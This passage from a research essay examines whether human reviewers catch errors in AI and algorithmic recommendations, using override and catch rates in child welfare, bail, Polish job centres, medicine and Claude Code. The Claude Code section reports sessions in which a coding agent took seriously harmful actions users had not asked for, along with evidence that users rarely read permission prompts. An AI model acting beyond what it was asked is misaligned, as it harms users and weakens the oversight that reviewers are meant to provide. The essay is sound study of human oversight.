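Overlap can also lead the reviewer to give the AI's agreement too much weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both raise the chance to 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag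 as independent confirmation in that case will be far too confident, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues work out how correlation neglect affects numerical estimates. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always helps on average, however weak the AI is. When overlap is above one half, advice from a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse, because they count the shared evidence twice and gain little new evidence.

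The following figures from their formulas assume that the person's evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, where precision is one divided by the error variance. With an overlap of two thirds, the person does best alone until the AI's precision reaches about 0.67 times their own. The person and the AI do best together from there up to about 1.11 times, and the AI does best alone beyond that. With an overlap above three quarters, the pair never does best. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never lose by seeing the advice. The model doesn't specify how large the overlap is in medicine or any other field.

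Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite evidence that people's decisions tend to correlate more with other people's than with machines'. A person may therefore catch errors in an AI's work that they would miss in a colleague's.

### When the AI's answer comes first

The switching share can be measured only if the reviewer had an answer to switch from. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered on their own before seeing the AI's answer. Reviewers who see the recommendation first may never form their own answer, in which case there is no switch to observe.

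Researchers can still estimate switching by comparing people who see the AI's answer with people who work unaided. Suppose that 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a case, but only 30% of the other group do. The drop of 10 percentage points is a quarter of the 40% who could have switched, so s is 0.25. Berger and colleagues used this method for the datasets in which different people worked with and without advice. It measures only the net change, so the estimate is zero if equal numbers of people move towards the AI and away from it.

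C and F don't have this problem. If we eventually learn the right answers, we can count how many wrong and right recommendations a reviewer overrides, even if we don't know what the reviewer would have decided alone.

### Why an override rate cannot show whether review works

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory describes how someone, such as a radar operator, picks out a signal from noise. In a review step, the signal is a wrong recommendation. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when it looks suspicious enough to pass some threshold.

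This separates two things that an override rate runs together. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard definition, the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The criterion is where the reviewer sets the threshold, and so how willing he or she is to override. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups,

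sensitivity = z(C) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(C) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher criterion means that the reviewer needs stronger grounds for an override.

The table shows four hypothetical reviewers of an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The last three have the same sensitivity and differ only in how willing they are to override the AI.

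| Reviewer | Override rate | C | F | Sensitivity | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 820 |
| Can tell right from wrong | 10% | 64% | 4% | 2.1 | 928 |
| Same ability, more willing | 23% | 87% | 16% | 2.1 | 844 |
| Same ability, less willing | 7% | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 934 |

The first two reviewers override equally often, with opposite results. The reviewer most willing to override catches the most errors but makes the decisions worse than the AI's own. The least willing gets the most decisions right, and has the best possible threshold for this sensitivity if all errors are equally bad.

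A very low override rate can also be right. If the AI's accuracy rose to 99% and the reviewer's sensitivity stayed at 2.1, the best threshold would lead to only about 19 overrides in 10,000 cases. Those overrides would correct 13 of the AI's 100 errors and change about 6 correct answers to wrong ones. We could not distinguish this reviewer from someone who was barely looking from the log alone. The review would also not be a strong safeguard, since 87 errors would still get through.

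Agreement rates have the same defect, because the agreement rate is one minus the override rate. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues compared medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then gave a final diagnosis. The final diagnoses agreed with the AI 71% of the time in a study of knee MRI scans and 72% in a study of spinal X-rays. But the radiologists reading the MRI scans switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of all cases, and their odds of being right barely improved. The orthopaedists reading the X-rays switched in 19% of all cases, and their odds doubled. The X-ray study had only seven participants and 12 images, so its figures are imprecise, but the comparison shows that an agreement rate reveals little about whether the AI changed anything.

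The threshold may also move as a reviewer works through many cases, although the formulas above treat it as fixed. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. The signal in this study was the theme, not an error by the AI.

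Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Their threshold fell further between the first ten trials and the last ten, whether or not the recommendation came with an explanation. It didn't fall for people who worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds. Solving twenty word puzzles is very different from reviewing immigration files for a year, but the experiment does show that recommendations can change which errors people make without changing their accuracy much. This matters wherever a false accusation and a missed culprit do different amounts of harm.

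### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers describe reliance as appropriate when people follow the AI's right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. The most common measures split the switching share in two, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. With two possible answers and independent errors,

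C = q × relative self-reliance

F = (1 − q) × (1 − relative AI reliance)

These measures are more informative than s alone, but they leave out how accurate the reviewer and the AI are. A reviewer could score highly on relative self-reliance and still catch few errors because their initial judgments were seldom right.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides how often people switch to right advice by how often they switch to wrong advice. The reviewer who switches 80% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong has a ratio of 4, and so does one who switches 4% and 1% of the time. In our example, the first gets 928 decisions right and the second only 806, because someone who almost never switches gains almost nothing from the AI.

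Counting mistakes can even lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose that s is 0.8 whether the AI is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer accepts 84 wrong recommendations and overrides 36 right ones, so the joint accuracy is 0.88. If the reviewer can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, the only way to raise that accuracy is to trust the AI more, even though the counts make it look as if the reviewer already trusts it too much.

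Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a way around it in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare the reviewer with two ideal decision-makers who have the same information. The first makes the best possible use of it, and the second does the same but must switch exactly as often as the reviewer. The performance gap between the two ideals is the loss from switching too much or too little, and the gap between the second ideal and the reviewer is the loss from switching in the wrong cases.

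We can apply this to the reviewer with a constant s of 0.39 if we assume, for simplicity, that the evidence in each file shows who is right whenever the reviewer and the AI disagree. The ideal decision-maker would then get 980 of 1,000 decisions right, missing only the 20 cases in which both are wrong. The same decision-maker, limited to switching in 39% of disagreements, would get about 901 right. The reviewer gets 839, which is 141 fewer than the ideal. About 79 of those are lost by switching too rarely and 62 by switching in the wrong cases.

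The two losses may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how often the AI is right may need to see its accuracy on past cases. Those who know its accuracy but can't or don't pick out its mistakes may need better information about each case or a stronger reason to examine it.

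## Override rates measured in working systems

Reviewers in working systems override anywhere from less than 1% to more than half of recommendations. The advice experiments help show which of these rates are surprising. In those experiments, people switched to the advice in about 29% to 39% of disagreements (the switching share, s) and otherwise kept their own answer. If reviewers at work do the same, they will override roughly two thirds of the recommendations they would have disagreed with unaided.

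Where records exist from before a system was introduced, we can use them to predict an override rate and compare it with the measured one. Without such records, we divide the measured rate by 0.61 or 0.71 to find how often reviewers would have had to disagree with the system, and then ask whether that is believable.

### Child welfare calls

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to "screen in" a case, meaning send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be placed outside the home or referred again. If the score for placement risk was 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

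*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 cases from before and after workers began using the tool. The tool was a fairly simple statistical model, so the study is dated as evidence about current AI. It is still very useful because it includes decisions that workers made without the tool, and because a software fault showed some workers wrong scores.

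Before the tool arrived, workers screened in 58% of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory, so their unaided decisions disagreed with about 42% of the labels. At the switching shares found in the advice experiments, they would override 26% to 30% of the labels. After it arrived, workers screened in 71% of such cases and closed 29%. The drop from 42% to 29% corresponds to a switching share of 0.31, within the experimental range.

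The prediction matches less exactly than it appears to. The fault kept the label off the screen in some of these cases, and workers closed 34% of the cases that did show it. Needing a supervisor's approval should also have discouraged overrides, whereas participants in an advice experiment can disagree without anyone's approval. Still, the prediction is roughly right for trained staff making decisions about real children.

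The fault was in the database queries that fed the model, which sometimes returned zero when the true value was not zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. When a case carried the mandatory label only because of a miscalculation, workers overrode it 43% of the time. For cases that deserved the label, the rate was about 29% and hardly varied with the score shown. If we count a miscalculated label as a wrong recommendation, C is 43% and F is about 29%. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed had a similar catch rate, roughly 45%, but a lower false override rate of 18%.

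With a C/F of only 1.5, the workers would improve on the labels only if fewer than about 60% of the labels were right. This is probably too harsh on the workers, because the score measures one kind of risk and the county expected them to weigh other things too, such as what the caller said and whether anyone had investigated the family recently. A worker may have been right to close a case even if its label was calculated correctly.

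The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigations that followed suggest they chose well. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

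The workers also seem to have done better with the tool than without it. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share of investigations that led to a new case or connected to an open one rose from 37% to 44%. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers were helped in catching errors by still being able to open the county's records. If the model had wrongly received a zero for a family's past contact with child welfare, workers could find the correct history in another system. They had also learned to read these records before the score existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Errors would be harder to catch if the model had the right data but weighed it badly, because the data would match the records.

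### Judges and risk scores

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of recommendations overall, across 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, but the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases. Because the overall rate averages these two rates, its match with the 16% to 18% we calculated for an imaginary reviewer means little.

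The judges overrode 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain. If they had responded to those recommendations as participants in the advice experiments responded to advice, they would have had to disagree with 76% to 89% of them when deciding unaided. The judges released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm considered low-risk, so at the top of that range, judges working alone would have released high-risk defendants about as often as low-risk ones. They more likely gave the recommendations to detain less weight than a typical participant gives advice.

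Angelova and colleagues compared defendants on either side of the score at which the recommendation changes from release to detain. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at that score, or 16% of the average release rate. So a worse score and a recommendation to detain together changed the outcome for perhaps one in six defendants whom the judges would otherwise have released.

The 12% override rate probably includes some cases in which the judge agreed with the algorithm that the defendant should be released. Judges could set money bail, and Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who didn't pay as detained, arguing that a high bail amount is in effect a decision to detain. But if a judge wanted to release someone and set bail at an amount the person turned out not to have, the case still counts as an override of a release recommendation.

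The judges also received advice from pretrial services officers, who recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm had similar politics and experience to the rest, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, adds that the better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or charges of violence against an adult. It treats this as only suggestive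 because there were just 62 judges.

Judges elsewhere also override recommendations often. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, followed its recommendations 70% of the time. A 30% override rate would imply that they would have disagreed with 42% to 49% of the recommendations if they had decided without seeing them, unless they too gave the advice unusually little weight.

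Some of these overrides may have been right. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges this assessment. Its results suggest that the recommendations may be harsher than necessary, so a judge who often releases people against them could be improving the outcome. The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city cannot show whether such overrides are right, because it makes its comparison at each judge's own release rate and does not determine how many people judges should release.

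Who benefits from overrides also varies. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the tool did not increase releases overall. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have meant longer sentences for young people, but judges spared many of them by departing from it. We could not have learned from override rates alone that judges added a bias in Kentucky and reduced one in Virginia.

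Recommendations can affect judges even when they contain no new information. Kentucky's judges already had an algorithm's risk predictions when the state added recommendations on bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions although the predictions stayed the same. Part of the reason may be that a judge who departs from a recommendation is visibly going against official advice, not just disagreeing about a number.

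### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A client counsellor interviewed the person and filled in a questionnaire, and software added up the points. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the questionnaire had 24 questions, and an answer could score at most 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third.

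The third profile was meant for people with the poorest job prospects, and it excluded them from most training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. About a third of the unemployed were in it. They could not appeal, so their only safeguard was the counsellor, who could change the profile.

Counsellors used their power to change the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures quoted by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The rate stayed below 4% for as long as the system ran. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so the changes were not confined to a small group. Counsellors had an average of 234 clients each in 2014. If they had profiled each client once, a rate of 0.58% would amount to an average of between one and two changes per counsellor.

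By the standard of the advice experiments, an override rate of 0.58% would mean that counsellors judging cases on their own would have disagreed with less than 1% of the profiles. There is good evidence that they disagreed much more often. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports a 2016 ministry survey answered by 327 job centres. About 45% said that profiling did not help them to direct assistance better, and 54% found the system too inflexible. National auditors also found that clients at most of the centres they inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could have put them in the wrong profile. The survey asked about the system as a whole, and an office can dislike a system without disputing most of its results, but it is hard to believe that these offices disagreed with fewer than one profile in a hundred.

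A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, but one who accepted it did not. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could check them. Privacy International objects to a similar asymmetry in the Home Office's system. Counsellors also had little time for the extra work. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the software could not answer from its records.

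Counsellors could also get the result they wanted more easily, through the way they recorded a client's answers. The client never saw the list of possible answers, so the counsellor decided which one fitted what the client had said. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", and others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. Choosing a different answer to one question could move the total by several points, perhaps across a threshold, and the system would not record an override.

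*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later study based on interviews, documents and statistics, concludes that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it openly, and that some worked around it instead. The official rate therefore understates counsellors' influence, but it probably also overstates how well the safeguard worked, because nobody could inspect or correct a judgement hidden in the answers. Workarounds could also hurt the client, as when a counsellor steered a homeless person into the profile with the least help.

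The questionnaire eventually circulated online, and according to Flaszyńska, some clients gave answers that would put them in the third profile so that the job centre would leave them alone. They kept their health insurance without having to look for work. No one has measured how often counsellors accepted profiles that clients had engineered in this way, or how often they noticed.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

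The most recent figures come from Claude Code, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic in which a model writes and runs code on a user's computer. Traditionally, the model has by default asked for permission before taking risky kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the model presented for approval. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it sells as part of the product, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

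The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone does not establish this. Going by the advice experiments, users would override 3% of commands if they disagreed with 4% to 5% when judging without the AI's recommendation. Most commands are routine, such as running a test or listing the files in a folder, so a careful user might well object to only about one in twenty.

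Anthropic also measured the catch rate in an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The 13.6% catch rate is far below the 61% to 71% predicted from the advice experiments. That prediction takes q to be close to 1 for these prompts, because nearly any programmer who reads a clearly dangerous command should recognise it as one. To get 13.6%, we would have to assume that only about one tester in five recognised the danger, and that these testers then stuck to their own judgement as often as people do in the experiments. The formula for the catch rate assumes that every reviewer has formed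 a judgement, but most of the other testers probably approved the prompt without reading it, so they had none to weigh against the command.

The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects. Someone who could lose a month of work has more reason to read a command that deletes files than someone paid to try out a tool in a disposable environment. The rate among ordinary users could therefore be higher than 13.6%.

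But users' settings suggest that many of them don't want to read the prompts either. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people had left switched on.

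Some evidence of missed errors also comes from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, and a model graded the harm. The figure also excludes harmful actions that users stopped, so it can't be used to calculate the share they caught.

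Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is that they stopped paying attention, but they might also have kept reading and come to need stronger grounds for refusing. Such thresholds can shift during a session, as they did in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands at each stage, which we would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

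### Why the rates differ so much

These systems differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a single cause. Comparisons within one system are more informative, and they suggest that the same people can override one kind of recommendation often and another rarely.

Much of the difference comes from how often the reviewer would disagree anyway. Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as commands. A plan describes what the model would build, and users know best what they wanted. The plan can differ from that in many ways, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a change. A single command gives a user much less to disagree with. Similarly, the bail judges are required by law to release most defendants, so a recommendation to detain, unlike one to release, goes against their usual decision.

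Making overrides harder does not always make them rare. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory, yet they closed a third of them. Polish counsellors only had to type a reason, but they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred in the early figures. One difference is that a supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it, while a Polish counsellor left a signed exception that the ministry could find. The counsellors could also avoid an override by choosing other answers, but the call workers could not do this because their score was calculated from county records.

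How often reviewers override an algorithm depends partly on whether they could be blamed for a bad decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice is easy to blame if that person commits a crime, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. The rate of misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance protected the judges more than the public.

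High volume leaves reviewers less time for each case and gets them used to approving. The Polish interviews show the time pressure at one understaffed office, which handled 60 to 70 people a day soon after profiling began. The coding experiment, the only one of these studies to follow reviewers through a long series of decisions, found that their catch rate fell by more than two thirds.

When nearly everything is harmless, reviewers also learn that checking seldom finds a problem. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that a user refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the rest. The user will refuse about 300 harmless commands and one or two dangerous ones. More than 99% of the refusals will be false alarms, and eight or nine dangerous commands will still run. This calculation combines data from testers and ordinary users, and ordinary users also refuse commands for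 reasons unrelated to danger. But any review step where errors are very rare has the same problem.

High override rates can come from misplaced confidence as well as good judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which the managers who most often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Only two of the systems in the table have a measured catch rate, and both measurements depended on knowing which recommendations were wrong. A software fault revealed this in one system, and researchers planted the errors in the other.

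| System | Override rate | Catch rate | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare calls, Allegheny County, 2016–17 | 34% of "mandatory" labels | 43% of labels due to a miscalculated score | Close to the estimate from advice experiments; workers could check the score against the records |
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic US city, 2016–20 | 18% overall; 12% of release and 54% of detain recommendations | Unknown, since detained defendants cannot show how they would have behaved | Judges gave detain recommendations little weight, and about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
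| Judges given the Public Safety Assessment | 30% | Unknown | Frequent overrides, some of which may correct harsh recommendations |
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland, 2014–19 | 0.58% in early figures; below 4% throughout | Unknown | Too low to reflect real agreement; some counsellors influenced the result through the answers they recorded |
| Claude Code, permission prompts, 2026 | 3% | 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, among paid testers | The override rate is plausible for careful users, but the catch rate suggests that most testers did not read the command |
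| Claude Code, plans, 2026 | 39% | Unknown | Users readily reject proposals when they know what they want |

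## When reviewers defer to wrong recommendations

Most of the coding testers who approved a dangerous command probably never read it. But a reviewer can also examine a case carefully, reach the right answer, and then abandon it because the AI recommended a different one. Researchers often call both automation bias, although the second can be reasonable.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

People show automation bias when they follow an automated system's wrong output, or miss something it failed to flag, because they didn't check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of error that result. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a tumour because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing. Review is a poor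 defence against errors of omission because nothing prompts the reviewer to look. If an organisation sends its reviewers only the cases the system has flagged, they never see the ones it missed.

Some systems give a verdict on every case. If such a system labels a diseased heart "normal", it both gives a wrong recommendation and fails to raise an alarm, so experiments with these systems usually count the two errors together.

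A reviewer can follow a wrong recommendation without showing automation bias. Suppose a dermatologist classifies 80% of moles correctly, her software classifies 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 230 of every 1,000 cases, and the software will be right in about 190 of those, or 83%. She thinks a particular mole is harmless, the software recommends removing it, and nothing in the patient's notes settles the matter. She removes it, and the laboratory finds that it was harmless. Removing it was still the sensible choice, because the software is usually right when they disagree and a needless removal does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

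If the notes had contained last month's biopsy result and she had not looked, that would have been automation bias. Deferring to a wrong recommendation is automation bias when the reviewer skips a check that was worth making, given how long the check takes, how likely an error is and how much harm the error would do.

Reviewers' trust in an AI can be reasonable and still leave an organisation without a safeguard. If the AI is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a full check takes five minutes, a reviewer will spend about 83 hours to find one error. A busy reviewer could justify skipping almost any one of those checks, but if they skip them routinely, nobody is likely to catch the error.

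### An AI that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a reliable AI breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and saw two visual displays of the sound.

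The researchers chose an answer to recommend for each recording and presented it as an AI's recommendation. In the first block of ten recordings, 90% of the recommendations were right. This fell to 60% in the second block, 50% in the third and zero in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Before the participants started, the researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, a figure taken from published results on this kind of software.

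Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to see the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer, and rated their confidence in it before they saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected the people who answered first to override more of the wrong recommendations.

Joint accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI alone would have scored 90% in the first block, so human review made the decisions worse. Even if every participant missed the one wrong recommendation in that block, they must have overridden almost one in ten of the right ones. In the other three blocks, when the AI was failing, participants did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided, so the AI's recommendations made them less accurate.

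Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate, C. It was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first, where guessing would have given 50%. But those who judged first often had the right answer and abandoned it, since their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly during the session. If they were right 75% of the time unaided, for example, they gave up about three in ten of their right answers.

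That is roughly how often people switch in ordinary advice experiments, where the advice is usually useful. These doctors therefore seem to have kept treating the AI as a normal adviser after it had become useless, and may not have been unusually gullible.

Only six participants (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The trials never showed the correct diagnosis, so participants could detect the decline only from how often the AI disagreed with them or from the mismatched displays. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Trust in the AI also fell, but later. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's because of the 96% figure. One disagreement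 with a system that is right 96% of the time should make a doctor doubt what they heard, but several in a row should make them doubt the system.

The 12.5-point difference between the two groups in the last block is uncertain. Each group had 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The experiment gives better evidence that judging first failed to help, at least in this form, than that it did harm.

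The experiment has other weaknesses. Reliability always fell in the same order, so the order itself may have caused some of the change. The researchers also can't separate the effect of ten wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched displays. Almost half the participants reported no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. A real malfunction would rarely take a system's reliability from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a subtler one would presumably be harder to notice. The researchers collected the data in 2023 and 2024, but the age of the technology matters little because they wrote the recommendations themselves.

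### Physicians and language models that err

Language models make mistakes and can present them persuasively. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers did not tell the physicians that some of the AI's answers would be wrong.

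The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It improved for 37 of the 46 and declined for one. The study had no group that reconsidered without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%). When none of the passages the AI cited seemed to support its wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers had convincing citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they had already accepted the answer.

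Here too, counting only the wrong recommendations that people followed would be misleading. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In 219 decisions, only the physician or only the AI was right at first, and in 171 of those it was the AI. A physician who disagreed with the AI and had no other information therefore had good reason to switch. Physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times, but they failed to adopt its right answer 61 times.

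*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received a version with errors in three of the six.

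Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained errors, so the gap on those three was presumably about twice as large.

The trial shows that errors in the advice lead to errors in the diagnoses, even among doctors with training. It does not show how many doctors would have been right without the advice, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. If good recommendations raise scores, doctors who get bad ones will score lower by comparison even if they ignore them all. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the second group missing out on help, rather than from following the errors.

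*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did include a group without AI. In this study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. Some radiologists worked alone, and others received GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was right in only 65% to 80% of these cases, depending on the format.

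When the model gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation and was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. The share was 30% when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. These figures overstate deference, because some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. The model also got somewhat different cases wrong in each format. Still, a gap this large suggests that how often doctors follow wrong advice depends a great deal on how it is presented.

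### Answering when one doesn't know

Besides accepting or rejecting a recommendation, reviewers can often say that they can't tell and pass the case to someone else or ask for more information. AI advice may make them less likely to do this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

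In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect didn't depend on people asking for help. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%, and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

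Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. When payment reminders appeared with every question, people who could ask for AI advice did so for 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. People with the same payments but no AI declined 41%. Money made people more careful, but didn't come close to cancelling the AI's effect.

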